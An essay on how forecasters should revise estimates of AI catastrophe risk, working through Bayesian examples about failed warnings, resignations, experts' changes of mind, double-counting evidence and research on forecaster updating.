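In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander considers people who warned that Russia might respond with a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more advanced arms. The United States sent three new weapons systems in turn, Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon, and some commentators concluded that the warnings had been wrong. Alexander compares the theory that each new system has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with the theory that it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds should multiply the first theory's odds by 0.98³, or about 0.94, after all three systems are sent without a nuclear strike. That leaves a 48.5% probability for the first theory and 51.5% for the second.

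When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the person who predicted it should lose more trust if they gave it a higher probability. Suppose you put a disaster at 0.00001% per year, a pundit puts it at 90%, and you think the two of you are equally likely to be right. Your combined estimate is 45%. After three safe years it should fall to about 0.09%, because three safe years had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the pundit was right. A pundit who had said 2% would have lost almost no credibility. You can't check people in this way if they warn that something "could happen any day" without giving a number.

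Alexander also compares AI to an experimental drug. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg might be unsafe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient survives each time, stops listening and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The chance that 1,000 mg will kill the patient is 50% at first and falls to 33% after the patient survives 500 mg, so there is reason to be less afraid of any particular dose. But the first 250 mg had a 12.5% chance of being lethal, and the step from 500 mg to 750 mg has a 17% chance, so there is no reason to be less careful about raising the dose.

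The analogy assumes that a lethal dose exists. Alexander argues that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists, and few skeptics would disagree, but many of them doubt that any level of ability would lead AI to kill everyone. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that no dose is lethal, surviving 500 mg lowers the chance that 1,000 mg is lethal from 25% to about 14%.

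The same arithmetic applies when something alarming does happen. If a fatal accident caused by an AI system was eventually likely under both the worrying and the reassuring theory, the first such accident, though tragic, should change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk only slightly.

### Resignations and changes of mind

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, many people took his resignation as evidence that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people resign this way when the danger is low. Large AI companies employ many people who worry about AI, so some will probably resign in protest in any year. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of at least one such resignation in a year at 90% if a catastrophe is coming and 70% if it isn't. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 and should raise a 10%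 estimate to 12.5%. A year without any would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of one third, and should lower the same 10% estimate to about 3.6%.

If someone who resigns reveals a new experiment or a hidden accident, the forecaster should judge that information directly and give the resignation itself little further weight, because the information probably explains why the person resigned.

Other people's changes of mind can reveal evidence that a forecaster hasn't seen. In the 2023 project, the most informative event before 2030 for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. The worried group would go from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median skeptic wouldn't move at all in response. The skeptics would go from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg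 and colleagues think participants probably treated such changes as signs that convincing evidence had appeared, and each group trusted only its own side to recognize it.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose a laboratory publishes a worrying result with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five experts raise their estimates after reading it. A forecaster who starts at 10% should go to about 18%. If she treats each expert's announcement as separate evidence of the same strength, she will multiply her odds by 2⁵, or 32, and end at 78%. News coverage makes this worse, since one result may reach her through a dozen articles and the reactions of her friends. Before revising again, she should ask what each person knows that she hasn't already taken into account.

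### How people revise in practice

People often change their estimates too little when the evidence is strong. In an experiment Ward Edwards described in 1968, a bag is equally likely to contain 700 red chips and 300 blue ones or the reverse. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that the bag is mostly red, but the right answer is 97%. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to react too much to weak evidence.

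Good forecasters mostly revise in small steps. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate people revised often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. But the people who revised in small steps also made better first forecasts, and frequent revisers looked at more information, so making smaller changes won't necessarily make a forecaster accurate.

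If evidence about AI arrives gradually, each revision should be very small. Suppose an expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% and will move to 5% if progress up to the end of 2030 is rapid. If the evidence of rapid progress arrives evenly over the next four years, each quarter should multiply her odds by only about 1.06. The first quarter would take her from 2% to 2.1%, and if she reported whole percentages, her published number wouldn't change for about a year. Strong evidence can still justify a sudden jump, as when astronomers rightly cut the estimated risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth from 1.5% to 0.28% in a day.

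Nobody yet knows whether forecasters revise their estimates of AI catastrophe well. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the conditional-trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five made no change. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two were responding to events or to the exercise of thinking through scenarios. LEAP may provide better evidence, because the same experts answer its surveys for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time LEAP's organizers repeated an old question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. If the organizers also repeat the catastrophe questions as 2030 approaches, they can compare how much the experts change their estimates with how much the experts said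 they would.
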